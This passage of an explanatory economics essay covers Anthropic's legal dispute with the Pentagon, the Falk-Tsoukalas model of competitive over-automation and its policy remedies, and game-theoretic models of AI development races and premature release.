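The same caution applies to Anthropic's prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and of customers delaying or abandoning purchases. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that it also warned that its views on AI safety could provoke "political backlash". Companies list many dangers in such documents, so the warnings are poor evidence of how large the losses will be.

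Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled on August 27 that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the parallel designation. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported at the time that Anthropic could not work for the Pentagon but could work for other agencies, and that defense contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

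The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic on September 25 by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling remained in effect. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

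This case may overstate what a company usually loses by slowing down alone. Losing a contract to OpenAI is an ordinary competitive penalty, but only a government can punish a company by banning it from dealing with unrelated contractors. Lin found that the Pentagon had not shown it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. A quiet refusal might have lost Anthropic only the agreement itself, worth up to $200 million. That is little more than 1% of Anthropic's $17 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, though it was about a seventh of its revenue in the same quarter of 2025. A smaller company, or Anthropic a year earlier, would have found the refusal much harder to afford.

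The growth in revenue does not prove that the dispute was harmless. Lin's injunction stopped most of the measures within a month, and Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If other companies believe this, they now expect a greater penalty for restraint.

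When Hegseth mentioned other vendors, he was claiming that the refusal was futile. OpenAI's deal partly supports him, since it showed that the Pentagon could get AI elsewhere. But he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to compel Anthropic to provide it, a threat he would hardly have needed if any model would do. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official was still emailing Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. By April the White House was discussing cooperation on Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. A company loses less and achieves more through restraint when its product is hard to replace.

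The Pentagon's supporters deny that a supplier should have such power. The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to one that becomes part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". In his view, people accountable to the public should make those decisions. His objection is strong against a company that changes its terms during a war, but weaker here, because the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years. Anthropic also could not enforce those limits technically, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

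### When restraint pays, and when automation backfires

Customers will pay for safety that protects them. In 2025 Claude received some of the highest US government certifications for cloud security, which made it eligible for more federal work. The ban on mass surveillance protected Americans whom the government might have watched, and the government, as the paying customer, regarded it as a defect. A company that advertises its AI as safe may offer either kind of protection, but only the kind the buyer wants is likely to bring in sales.

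Automation can also cost a firm more than it saves. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna scaled back its automation but kept the assistant, which went on handling most inquiries.

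The Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, but dropped the plan in August 2025. The bank had said the system was reducing the number of calls. The workers' union replied that calls were increasing and that managers had to answer phones, and the bank admitted that its assessment had been wrong. The bank didn't need an agreement with its rivals, because reversing the mistake could improve its own position and carried no competitive penalty.

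These cases are a poor guide to harms that fall on someone else. Suppose ten competing firms can each save $1 million by automating a department, but doing so causes $3 million in harm. If all the harm falls on the firm that automates, for example through lost customers, that firm loses $2 million overall and has good reason to reverse its decision. If the harm spreads evenly over all ten firms, each bears only $300,000 of the harm it causes and gains $700,000 by automating. When all ten automate, each saves $1 million but suffers $3 million in harm, yet any firm that reverses alone loses another $700,000. If the harm falls entirely on the public, each firm keeps its $1 million and has no financial reason to want even a joint slowdown.

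A firm may fail to correct even a harm to itself if the harm comes slowly. Klarna could hear complaints within months, while Ana and Ben, the rival accountants who have stopped training beginners, will not run short of experienced staff for ten years. Ana may hope that by then she can hire people Ben has trained, which would shift part of her loss to him.

Whether a company corrects a harmful use of automation can also depend on what its competitors do. A company with poor automated service loses customers over it only if they can switch to a company where people still answer the phone. If every company in the industry has automated its service, dissatisfied customers have nowhere better to go, so no company loses the business that would have made it reconsider.

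## Why firms may automate more than suits them all

The earlier example of ten firms, each saving $1 million by automating a department, took the $3 million in harm as given. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026, revised June), Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas derive such a harm from layoffs. In their model, people who lose their jobs to AI spend less, including at the firms that replaced them. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but most of the lost sales fall on its competitors.

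Falk and Tsoukalas assume that every firm can see how layoffs reduce everybody's sales, and ask whether recognizing this harm is enough to stop them.

### How the model works

In a simple model, a sector has *N* identical firms, and each employs one worker per task at a wage *w*. AI can do a task at cost *c*, so automating it saves *s* = *w* − *c* before integration costs. Each task is harder to integrate than the last. Once a firm has automated a share *a* of its tasks, it pays *ka* to integrate the next one, so a higher *k* means this cost rises faster.

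Two more numbers describe the workers. The first, λ (lambda), is the share of their income that they spend on this sector's products. The second, η (eta), is the share of a displaced worker's wage that he or she gets back, through a new job, benefits or some other source. A displaced worker therefore loses (1 − η)*w* of income, and for each automated task the sector loses sales of

ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*.

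All the firms produce the same amount and sell it at the same price, so they divide the sector's sales equally. When one firm automates another task, the sector loses ℓ, but the firm itself loses only ℓ/*N*. It goes on automating until the saving from the next task no longer exceeds the integration cost plus its own part of the lost sales. It stops where *s* = *ka* + ℓ/*N*, which means that it automates the share

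*a* = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*.

A single manager who ran all the firms to maximize their joint profit would count the whole loss of ℓ instead. The manager would stop at (*s* − ℓ)/*k*, the cooperative optimum. Subtracting this from the share that competing firms choose gives the over-automation gap:

ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

These formulas hold as long as both shares lie between 0 and 1. The share a firm chooses does not depend on what its rivals do, because their layoffs reduce its sales by the same amount however many of its own tasks it automates. Choosing that share is therefore a dominant strategy.

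### An example with seven firms

Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with seven firms, a wage of 1 and an AI cost of 0.3, so each automated task saves 0.7. Workers spend half of their income in the sector (λ = 0.5), displaced workers get back 30% of their wages (η = 0.3), and *k* is 1. A displaced worker loses 0.7 of income and would have spent half of that in the sector, so the sector loses 0.35 in spending (ℓ). The firm that dismissed the worker bears a seventh of this loss, or 0.05.

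Each firm therefore automates 65% of its tasks (0.7 − 0.05), although their joint profit would be highest if each automated 35% (0.7 − 0.35).

To see what the gap costs, compare each firm's profit with what it would earn if nobody automated. Per task, the change is

*sa* − ℓ*ā* − *ka*²/2,

where *ā* is the average share that the seven firms automate. If they all automate 35%, each saves 0.245 per task, loses 0.1225 in sales and spends 0.061 on integration, for a gain of 0.061. If they all automate 65%, the saving rises to 0.455, but the lost sales rise to 0.2275 and the integration cost to 0.211, which leaves a gain of 0.016. The firms have automated away about three-quarters of what they could have gained. Their workers' total income, including what displaced workers get back, falls to 54.5% of its original level instead of 75.5%.

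A firm that sees all this coming still has no reason to stop at 35%, as the same formula shows:

| One firm's gain per task | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| **It automates 35%** | 0.061 | −0.029 |
| **It automates 65%** | 0.106 | 0.016 |

Automating 65% leaves a firm better off by 0.045 in both columns. A firm that holds back alone ends up worse off than if AI had never arrived, because its rivals' layoffs hurt it and it saves less than they do. With only these two options, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.

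*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) suggests that firms could instead be in an assurance game. In its model, layoffs also shrink the market, but a firm can use the same AI either to replace workers or in a way that needs many of them. The second use is profitable only if the market is large enough, and the market is larger when other firms keep their payrolls. Under some conditions, each firm's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. Firms in that position might avoid the layoffs if they could trust one another, whereas trust alone would change nothing for the seven firms above.

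### Why cheap AI may not leave owners in a trap

Falk and Tsoukalas also consider the case where AI is equally easy to fit into every task (*k* = 0). Each firm then automates everything or nothing. Automating everything is the dominant strategy if the saving exceeds the firm's own part of the lost sales (*N* > ℓ/*s*). But this harms the firms only if the saving is smaller than the sector's whole loss (*s* < ℓ). The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma only if both conditions hold.

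The seven firms do not meet the second condition. Each automated task saves its firm 0.7 and costs the sector 0.35 in sales. Without integration costs, every firm would therefore gain 0.35 per task if they all automated everything, and their owners would have no reason to sign a pact against it.

If AI costs 0.8 instead of 0.3, it saves only 0.2 per task, which is less than the 0.35 in lost sales, and two firms are enough to meet the condition on *N*. At that cost, each firm loses 0.15 per task if all seven automate everything. A firm that holds out alone loses 0.30, and a firm that automates alone gains 0.15. So when AI is easy to integrate, owners are trapped only if it is not much cheaper than the people it replaces. With the example's values for λ and η, AI has to cost more than 65% of the wage.

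Falling integration costs have a similar effect. If *k* drops from 1 to 0.65, the seven firms automate all their tasks, while the cooperative optimum rises only to 54%, so the gap widens to 46 points. At *k* = 0.35, full automation also maximizes joint profit and the gap disappears, but the workers' total income has fallen to 30% of its original level. Falk and Tsoukalas warn against treating the gap's disappearance as good news, because the gap measures only what the firms lose by failing to cooperate.

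### More competitors and more productive AI

A monopolist bears all the lost sales, so it stops at the cooperative optimum. The gap from that optimum is 17.5 points with two firms and 30 with seven, and it approaches 35 with a very large number. Competition widens the gap because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage it does, though competition usually pushes firms toward what their customers want. This is a weak argument for monopoly, because the model leaves out the usual objection that a monopolist restricts output to raise its price.

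Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem generally persists even when falling profits drive some firms out of the market. The firms that remain still pass most of the damage on to each other, unless entering the market is so expensive that very few firms can survive in it.

Making AI cheaper leaves the gap unchanged, because a larger saving *s* raises the share of tasks firms automate and the cooperative optimum by the same amount. If the cost of AI fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the seven firms would automate 85% of their tasks and the optimum would be 55%, still 30 percentage points lower.

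When AI produces more than the workers it replaces, the gap widens between how much firms automate and how much would maximize their joint profit. Suppose seven firms each make 100 units, and one of them automates and raises its output to 120. Its share of sales rises from 14.3% to 16.7% (120 of 720 units), which gives it a further reason to automate. When the others follow, each firm is back at 14.3%, and the extra output has only lowered the price. The firms automate more than they would if AI only matched the workers' output, but the amount that maximizes their joint profit is the same.

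### Which policies close the gap

A policy can change how much firms automate only if it changes what they gain or lose from automating one more task. The table applies the model's formulas to the seven firms.

| Policy | Share firms automate | Share that maximizes joint profit | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
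| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Retraining that raises η to 0.6 | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A universal basic income gives everybody the same payment, whether or not they have a job. Firms sell more as a result, but a firm's sales rise by the same amount whether it keeps a worker or replaces her. The payment could even widen the gap by making the sector profitable enough to attract more firms. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision to automate either. If the government takes 30% of a firm's profit, the firm still does best by choosing whatever earns the most before tax.

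Giving workers a share of the profits helps a little. Automation beyond the cooperative optimum lowers total profit, so workers with shares have less to spend, which gives each firm slightly more reason to hold back. But even if workers received all the profits, they would spend only half of that money in the sector. No firm would start sharing profits by itself, either, because for every dollar it gave its workers, they would spend 50 cents in the sector and the firm would get back about 7 cents.

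Retraining narrows the gap between how much firms automate and how much would suit them all, but it doesn't reduce automation. If displaced workers got back 60% of their wages instead of 30%, firms would automate slightly more, but much more of that automation would be worthwhile. An agreement among only some of the firms would also close only part of the gap.

Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a corrective tax on automation closes it completely. A firm already bears ℓ/*N* of the lost sales from each automated task, so the tax has to cover the part that falls on its rivals:

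ℓ(1 − 1/*N*).

For the seven firms, the tax is 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30, which cuts the saving from an automated task from 0.7 to 0.4. Each firm also loses 0.05 in sales of its own, leaving 0.35, so it automates 35% of its tasks. If AI were more productive, the tax would have to be higher, because it would also have to offset the incentive to take sales from rivals.

The tax doesn't need to be exact, assuming the government can measure automation at all. At half the correct rate, the firms would automate 50% of their tasks and gain 0.050 each, three-quarters of what they lose by over-automating.

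Whether firms would welcome the tax depends on where the money goes. Each firm pays 0.30 on 35% of its tasks, an average of 0.105 per task. That turns its gain of 0.061 into a loss of 0.044, which is worse than the 0.016 it earned in the trap. Firms would be better off than without the tax only if the government returned more than 57% of the revenue to them, in payments that did not depend on how much each firm automated. If displaced workers received most of the money, the owners could reasonably prefer the trap, even though Falk and Tsoukalas describe the tax as a way of eliminating waste that harms both workers and owners.

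### An objection from a supporter of basic income

Scott Santens, who founded an organization that campaigns for basic income, says in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the model's result follows from Falk and Tsoukalas treating basic income as a constant that cannot affect anybody's behavior. He argues that a real basic income would let people retrain, start businesses or wait for a better job, all of which could raise η. It could also lead them to buy more things made by people, such as live music, whereas the model has only one kind of product.

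Falk and Tsoukalas caution that the result does not cover every form of basic income. But Santens has to show that basic income would raise η. People receive it whether or not they lose their jobs, so the payment itself replaces none of the income lost in a layoff. It raises η only if laid-off workers later earn more than they otherwise would, and those who wait for a better job earn less in the meantime. Santens cites a study of Alaska, which has paid all its residents a dividend since 1982. The study found no effect on overall employment and an increase in part-time work. This is evidence that such payments don't stop people from working, but it does not show how much income people recover after a layoff.

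His broader objection is that the harm comes from a system in which people lose their income when they lose their jobs, not from automation itself. He would therefore tax automation to pay for a basic income and let automation proceed as fast as is safe. The model partly supports him. If displaced workers got back all their lost wages, ℓ would be zero, and there would be no reason to slow automation to protect the firms' sales. However, that would take payments that rise when a person loses a job, such as wage insurance, rather than a basic income that pays everyone the same.

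Falk and Tsoukalas come closer to his position when they consider a future in which AI does nearly all work so cheaply that full automation maximizes profit. There would then be no excess automation for a tax to correct. Workers would still have lost their wages, so Falk and Tsoukalas recommend taxing profits to pay for a basic income.

### Whether the lost spending comes back

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector, but relaxing this assumption changes the result less than one might expect. If owners spent half their profits there, just as workers spend half their wages there, the seven firms would still automate 61% of their tasks.

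A more serious objection is that money leaving one sector goes to another. The economist Brian Albrecht made this argument in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Economic Forces, 2026), a few days before Falk and Tsoukalas published their paper. He was criticizing a scenario by the firm Citrini Research, in which AI layoffs cause a deep recession by 2028. Every dollar of output is a dollar of income for somebody, he wrote, so income that workers lose goes to the owners of capital, who spend it or save it. Their savings pay for investment, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies are putting into data centers. He accepted that panics and downward spirals happen, but thought anyone predicting one must explain why falling prices would not stop it.

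Falk and Tsoukalas reply that rich owners already have the everyday goods they want and put extra income into luxuries and financial assets. A company that makes cheap clothes cannot quickly start making yachts. This supports the claim that mass-market firms would lose sales, but it doesn't show that firms as a whole would, because the makers of luxuries and data-center equipment would sell more. Those companies would have no reason to join a pact to slow automation.

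A further difficulty is that interest rates tend to fall when income moves to owners who save more of it. Lower rates encourage other people and companies to borrow, invest and spend. If rates could fall as far as necessary, total spending would recover. Layoffs would then move sales from some firms to others without reducing the total, and economists would normally see no need for a corrective tax. Falk and Tsoukalas accept this, but they argue that the loss is real when interest rates are too close to zero to fall enough, or when displaced workers cannot borrow against their expected future earnings. They have not proved this part of the argument, because their model covers a single period and has no interest rate.

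Economists who do include interest rates also find that AI can reduce demand, but they give central banks a larger role. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that AI may cause a slump by moving income away from workers, who spend more of it than owners do. A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates, but this risks higher inflation. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, similarly find that when employers cannot easily cut wages, AI causes unemployment unless the central bank responds, and that the bank cannot direct its help to the sectors AI affects most.

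A tax on automation is therefore not the only possible response to a fall in total spending. The case for it is strongest if central banks can no longer cut interest rates, or if the damage is concentrated in industries that lower rates do little to help.

### One sector, fixed wages and falling prices

Setting λ at 0.5 means that workers spend half their income on the products of the industry that employs them. Few real industries come close. People who work in call centers, for example, buy almost nothing from call centers. If workers spent 2% of their income in their own sector, the gap between how much the seven firms chose to automate and how much suited them jointly would shrink from 30 points to about 1.

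Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single sector understates the problem, because layoffs in one sector also reduce sales in others. They may be right about the total damage, but if most of it falls on other industries, the call-center companies would gain almost nothing from an agreement among themselves. The firms that would gain from joint restraint would be spread across the economy, and far too many to negotiate a pact. A tax based only on the harm within each industry would also be too low.

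Wages may also fall as more people look for work, which makes workers cheaper relative to AI. Albrecht argues from comparative advantage that even if AI were better than people at everything, people would still have work in the tasks where AI's advantage was smallest, although perhaps at lower pay. Falk and Tsoukalas try a version of the example in which the wage drops by half a percent for every percent of tasks that firms automate. The firms then automate 44% of their tasks and the optimum is 26%, so the gap narrows to 18 points. It would close completely only if wages fell to the cost of AI. This correction comes at workers' expense, since at 44% automation the wage is 22% lower for everyone who still has a job.

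The model assumes that all workers are alike, but automation can raise some workers' pay. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy with two skill levels, in which automation lowers the income of low-skilled workers and sharply raises that of high-skilled workers. The high-skilled workers would have reason to oppose a slowdown even if most workers supported it.

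Falling prices weaken the claim that over-automation leaves everybody worse off. The seven firms produce as much after the layoffs as before, so the lost spending lowers the price rather than the quantity sold. Suppose the sector's workers originally bought half of its output and people elsewhere bought the rest. When the firms automate 65% of their tasks, the workers' income falls by 45.5%, but the price falls by 23%, so they buy only about 29% less from the sector. The other customers get about 29% more for the same money.

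Falk and Tsoukalas measure welfare by adding up profits and workers' incomes in money, which leaves out this benefit. They acknowledge the problem for highly productive AI, where lower prices let people consume more than the money totals show. In the model, with wages fixed, a planner who gave workers' income one-third of the weight and profits two-thirds would ban automation in the seven firms altogether, but might allow some if the planner also counted the lower prices.

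### When firms would automate too little

The gap closes if displaced workers recover all the income they lost. If they move into better-paid jobs, η is greater than 1 and the gap reverses. If they earn 20% more than before, for example, each automated task adds 0.1 to the sector's sales, but the firm that automates it gets only a seventh of that. The seven firms then automate 71% of their tasks, although 80% would be best for them as a group, so the correct policy is a subsidy.

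Falk and Tsoukalas take this possibility seriously because past technologies often led eventually to better-paid work, and building data centers and power plants is already creating skilled jobs. But they think η is below 1 in most economies, because earlier studies found that people who lost their jobs earned much less for a long time afterward. Both may be true, because a technology can make a society richer while many of the workers it displaced never recover their old pay.

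Layoffs can also be excessive for a reason unrelated to competition. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2025), as Falk and Tsoukalas describe it, concerns displaced workers who cannot borrow while they look for new work. Firms ignore this hardship, so even a monopoly would automate too much. Beraja and Zorzi would slow automation to protect workers. Falk and Tsoukalas would slow it even if they cared only about profits, and the problem they describe would disappear under a monopoly.

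The two arguments are closer than this suggests. In March, Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that their result held even if everyone could borrow freely, but in the June version, workers' inability to borrow is one of the two conditions that can make the lost spending a real loss. If this condition is the main one in practice, helping displaced workers borrow or replacing their income would reduce both problems, and an agreement among firms would matter less.

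### What layoffs show about lost income

The size of the gap depends heavily on η, the share of their wages that workers displaced by AI recover, which nobody has yet measured well. An η of 0.3 means that they lose 70% of their wages. If they recovered 75% instead, the seven firms would automate 68% of their tasks and the optimum would be 57.5%, a gap of about 11 percentage points.

Layoff announcements can't be used to measure η, because they include how many people lost jobs but not what those people earned afterward. Technology companies laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025, and AI was a main reason in more than half of the cases, according to a count cited by Falk and Tsoukalas. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Companies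 may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Total employment is no better a guide, because it had changed little by early 2026, which could mean either that displaced workers quickly found new jobs or that AI had displaced very few people. Layoff figures also leave out young people whom companies never hired, even though their lost wages reduce spending just as much.

National spending figures combine displaced workers with everyone else. Total spending can stay steady for a while because displaced workers draw on savings or borrow, or because wealthier households spend more. To estimate η, researchers would have to track the earnings of workers displaced by AI for several years and compare them with the earnings of similar workers who kept their jobs.

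Falling profits could also be a warning sign, which researchers could look for without knowing η. A technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, at least at first, but in the model profits can fall when many competing firms lay off large numbers of workers at the same time. Such a fall would be hard to explain without the lost spending. But stable or rising profits would not refute the model. The seven firms in the example still earn slightly more than they did before AI, and they would earn less only if AI cost more than 0.35 instead of 0.3. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. They acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for such a fall to appear, and they describe their result as a vulnerability in the economy, not a diagnosis of a present crisis.

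## Races to be first, and whether rivals would slow if others did

In Falk and Tsoukalas's model of layoffs, a firm gains nothing by automating before its rivals do. In other markets, the first company may win customers who never leave or a lead that rivals can't overcome. Competitors then have a further reason to hurry, and so to cut back on testing, training and human checks, which take time.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The less safety the winner keeps, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. They found that adding more teams can raise the risk. More surprisingly, they found that telling the teams more about one another's progress can also raise it, because a team that knows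 a rival is close behind has more reason to give up safety.

### How the number of firms changes the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examined how the structure of the industry affects the risk of catastrophe. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely when AGI arrives but delays its arrival. A catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

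If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its own into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of reaching AGI, allowing for the risk of catastrophe, turns from positive to negative. The firms keep racing even then.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. With three firms, the risk of catastrophe is 40%, so the winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100, or 20. With six firms, the risk is 60%, and the winner can expect −20. All six would be better off if nobody built AGI, because each would then get 0. But if one firm drops out and the risk stays at 60%, that firm expects −60. If it stays in, it has a one-in-six chance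 of winning and expects about −53, so it keeps racing.

Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources lower the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives, because firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Above it, they raise the risk. A limit on computing power would therefore always delay AGI, but if there are fewer firms than the critical number, it could also make AGI more dangerous when it arrives. The critical number depends on how firms value the prize and the catastrophe, so it is hard to tell whether today's industry is above or below it.

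Unlike firms in the layoffs model, firms in the AGI race respond to one another. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. All of them may end up better off. A government project that put safety before speed could also slow private developers. This weakens the argument that slowing alone is futile, but a company that slows may still lose ground, because its rivals may not slow by as much. The commitment must also be hard to reverse, because rivals who expect the company to speed up again have little reason to slow down.

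In the model, firms have a selfish reason to want common rules, because a rule that slows everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to neglect safety to keep up. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that companies may call for regulation without being especially public-spirited. In some circumstances the model also implies that fewer competitors would be better, and established companies would like a rule limiting the number of competitors even if they did not care about safety.

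### When releasing early pays

Competition can also push firms to release AI before testing it properly. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) call it a race to the bottom when two firms both release early even though their joint profit would be highest if both waited.

The following example applies their formulas to invented numbers. Two firms can each release an AI system now, or test it for a year and release it only if it is safe. A safe system with the whole market to itself earns $100 million a year. The two systems have a 20% chance of sharing a dangerous flaw, which testing would certainly reveal. If the firms release flawed systems, they pay $450 million in damages and withdraw them.

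If both firms test first, there is an 80% chance that they will split $100 million next year, so each expects $40 million. If both release now, they also split this year's profits or damages, an expected loss of $5 million each, which leaves each with $35 million. A firm that releases alone bears the whole expected loss of $10 million this year, but if the system is safe, it keeps more than half of the market next year, so its expected profit depends on how large a share it keeps.

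| One firm's expected profit, in $ million | First firm keeps 55% | First firm keeps 60% | First firm keeps 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Both release now | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| It releases now, the rival tests | 34 | 38 | 46 |
| It tests, the rival releases now | 36 | 32 | 24 |

At 70%, releasing now is better whatever the rival does (46 against 40, and 35 against 24), so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 60%, a firm does best by testing if its rival tests and by releasing if its rival releases. This is an assurance game, where Choi and colleagues attribute the bad outcome to the fear of missing out. At 55%, both firms test first and need no agreement.

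The assurance game arises here partly because a firm that releases at the same time as its rival pays only half of the damages. If each firm had to pay in full for its own system, it would have less reason to rush when its rival does.

A race to the bottom also becomes more likely as the firms' systems grow more alike. If one firm's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, so the two will have to share next year's market, which makes a head start more valuable. For example, if the first firm gets a 65% share, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma when their systems always share the same flaws, but in an assurance game when the flaws are independent.

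It is unclear how much of the market a pioneer keeps. Choi and colleagues expect the advantage of being first to be large, because early users supply data that improves the product, a company can use its best AI to develop the next version, and customers find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. They also cite economists who think the data matters less when rivals can get similar data or when additional data soon stops improving the AI much.

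Competition can also lead firms to release too slowly for their own good. If testing is unreliable and the systems are alike, each firm may wait for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. An agreement to slow down would then make things worse.

### What a firm would do if its rivals stopped

Whether rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on what each would do if it were sure the others were holding back. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes these answers as a sign that each company would slow down only if its rivals did. Neither man committed himself to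 anything, so it is worth working out which payoffs would make their answers true.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, does this for two sides that could each build superintelligent AI. Let *W* be what a side gains by winning with an AI that it controls, and let the other side lose the same amount. Let *p* be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, which costs both sides *D*. If neither builds, both get 0. A side that builds while the other holds back can expect

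(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*.

If this is above zero, building is the dominant strategy and the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is below zero, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so they are in an assurance game. The game changes at *p* = *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is a risk of 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. The table shows one side's payoffs above and below this threshold, with *W* at 100 and *D* at 900.

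| | 5% risk of losing control | 20% risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 50 | −100 |
| Both build | −45 | −180 |
| The other side builds alone | −140 | −260 |

The essay is a reply to people who say that nobody can stop the race. One of them, Hunter Ash, argued that deterrence would work only if the risk of doom were "well north of 50%". By the formula, a risk below 50% is enough if the harm from catastrophe exceeds the benefit of winning.

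Ash also feared what would happen to the side that came second. That fear cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't change what a side gains by building alone, but it does mean the sides must trust each other more. At a 20% risk, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 44% likely to hold back. If coming second were twice as bad, that threshold would rise to 55%.

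One reader of the essay objected that leaders may value winning far more than the essay assumes, for example if they hope that advanced AI will save them from aging and death. A higher value of winning (*W*) makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. Two rivals may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 5% and the other at 20%, the optimist will build regardless of what the pessimist does, and the pessimist, knowing this, will build too. Evidence that persuaded the optimist could then do more to slow the race than any promise from the pessimist. The research organization RAND modeled how states weigh the benefits of being first against the risks, and its results suggest that their incentives will continue to favor acceleration.

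Whether a firm would slow down if its rival did can change during a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop a technology that could cause a disaster and wipe out both their profits. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2% if its rival stood still. The firm continues as long as the risk of disaster that month is below 2%, even if its rival has stopped. Above 2%, it would rather stop, provided the rival stops too. Part of the 2% gain comes from customers taken from the rival, so a monopolist would usually stop earlier. Two companies that refuse to slow down today might therefore want a joint halt later, when the technology is more dangerous.

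Gradual harm from automation is less likely than a race to superintelligence to produce an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. If superintelligence causes a catastrophe, the winner of the race suffers along with everyone else, which can make building it unattractive even to a side with no competitors. But a firm that lays off workers or stops training beginners leaves much of the harm to others, so it may keep automating even if its rivals hold back.

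### Repeated dealings, detection and lasting leads

Firms in a prisoner's dilemma may still restrain themselves if they face the same choice repeatedly. In the earlier example, each firm earns 3 a year if both slow, 2 if both automate, and 4 if it automates while the other slows. Suppose both firms promise to slow, and each warns that it will automate forever if the other cheats. A firm that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. Let *d* be the value a firm puts on a unit of profit next year compared with this year, allowing for the chance that the competition will have ended by then. Slowing pays if *d* is at least 0.5.

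The pact is harder to keep if cheating takes longer to detect. If a firm can cheat for two years before its rival notices, *d* has to be at least 0.71, and for three years, at least 0.79. A firm that expects to be sold next year, or to run out of money, may have a *d* below both figures.

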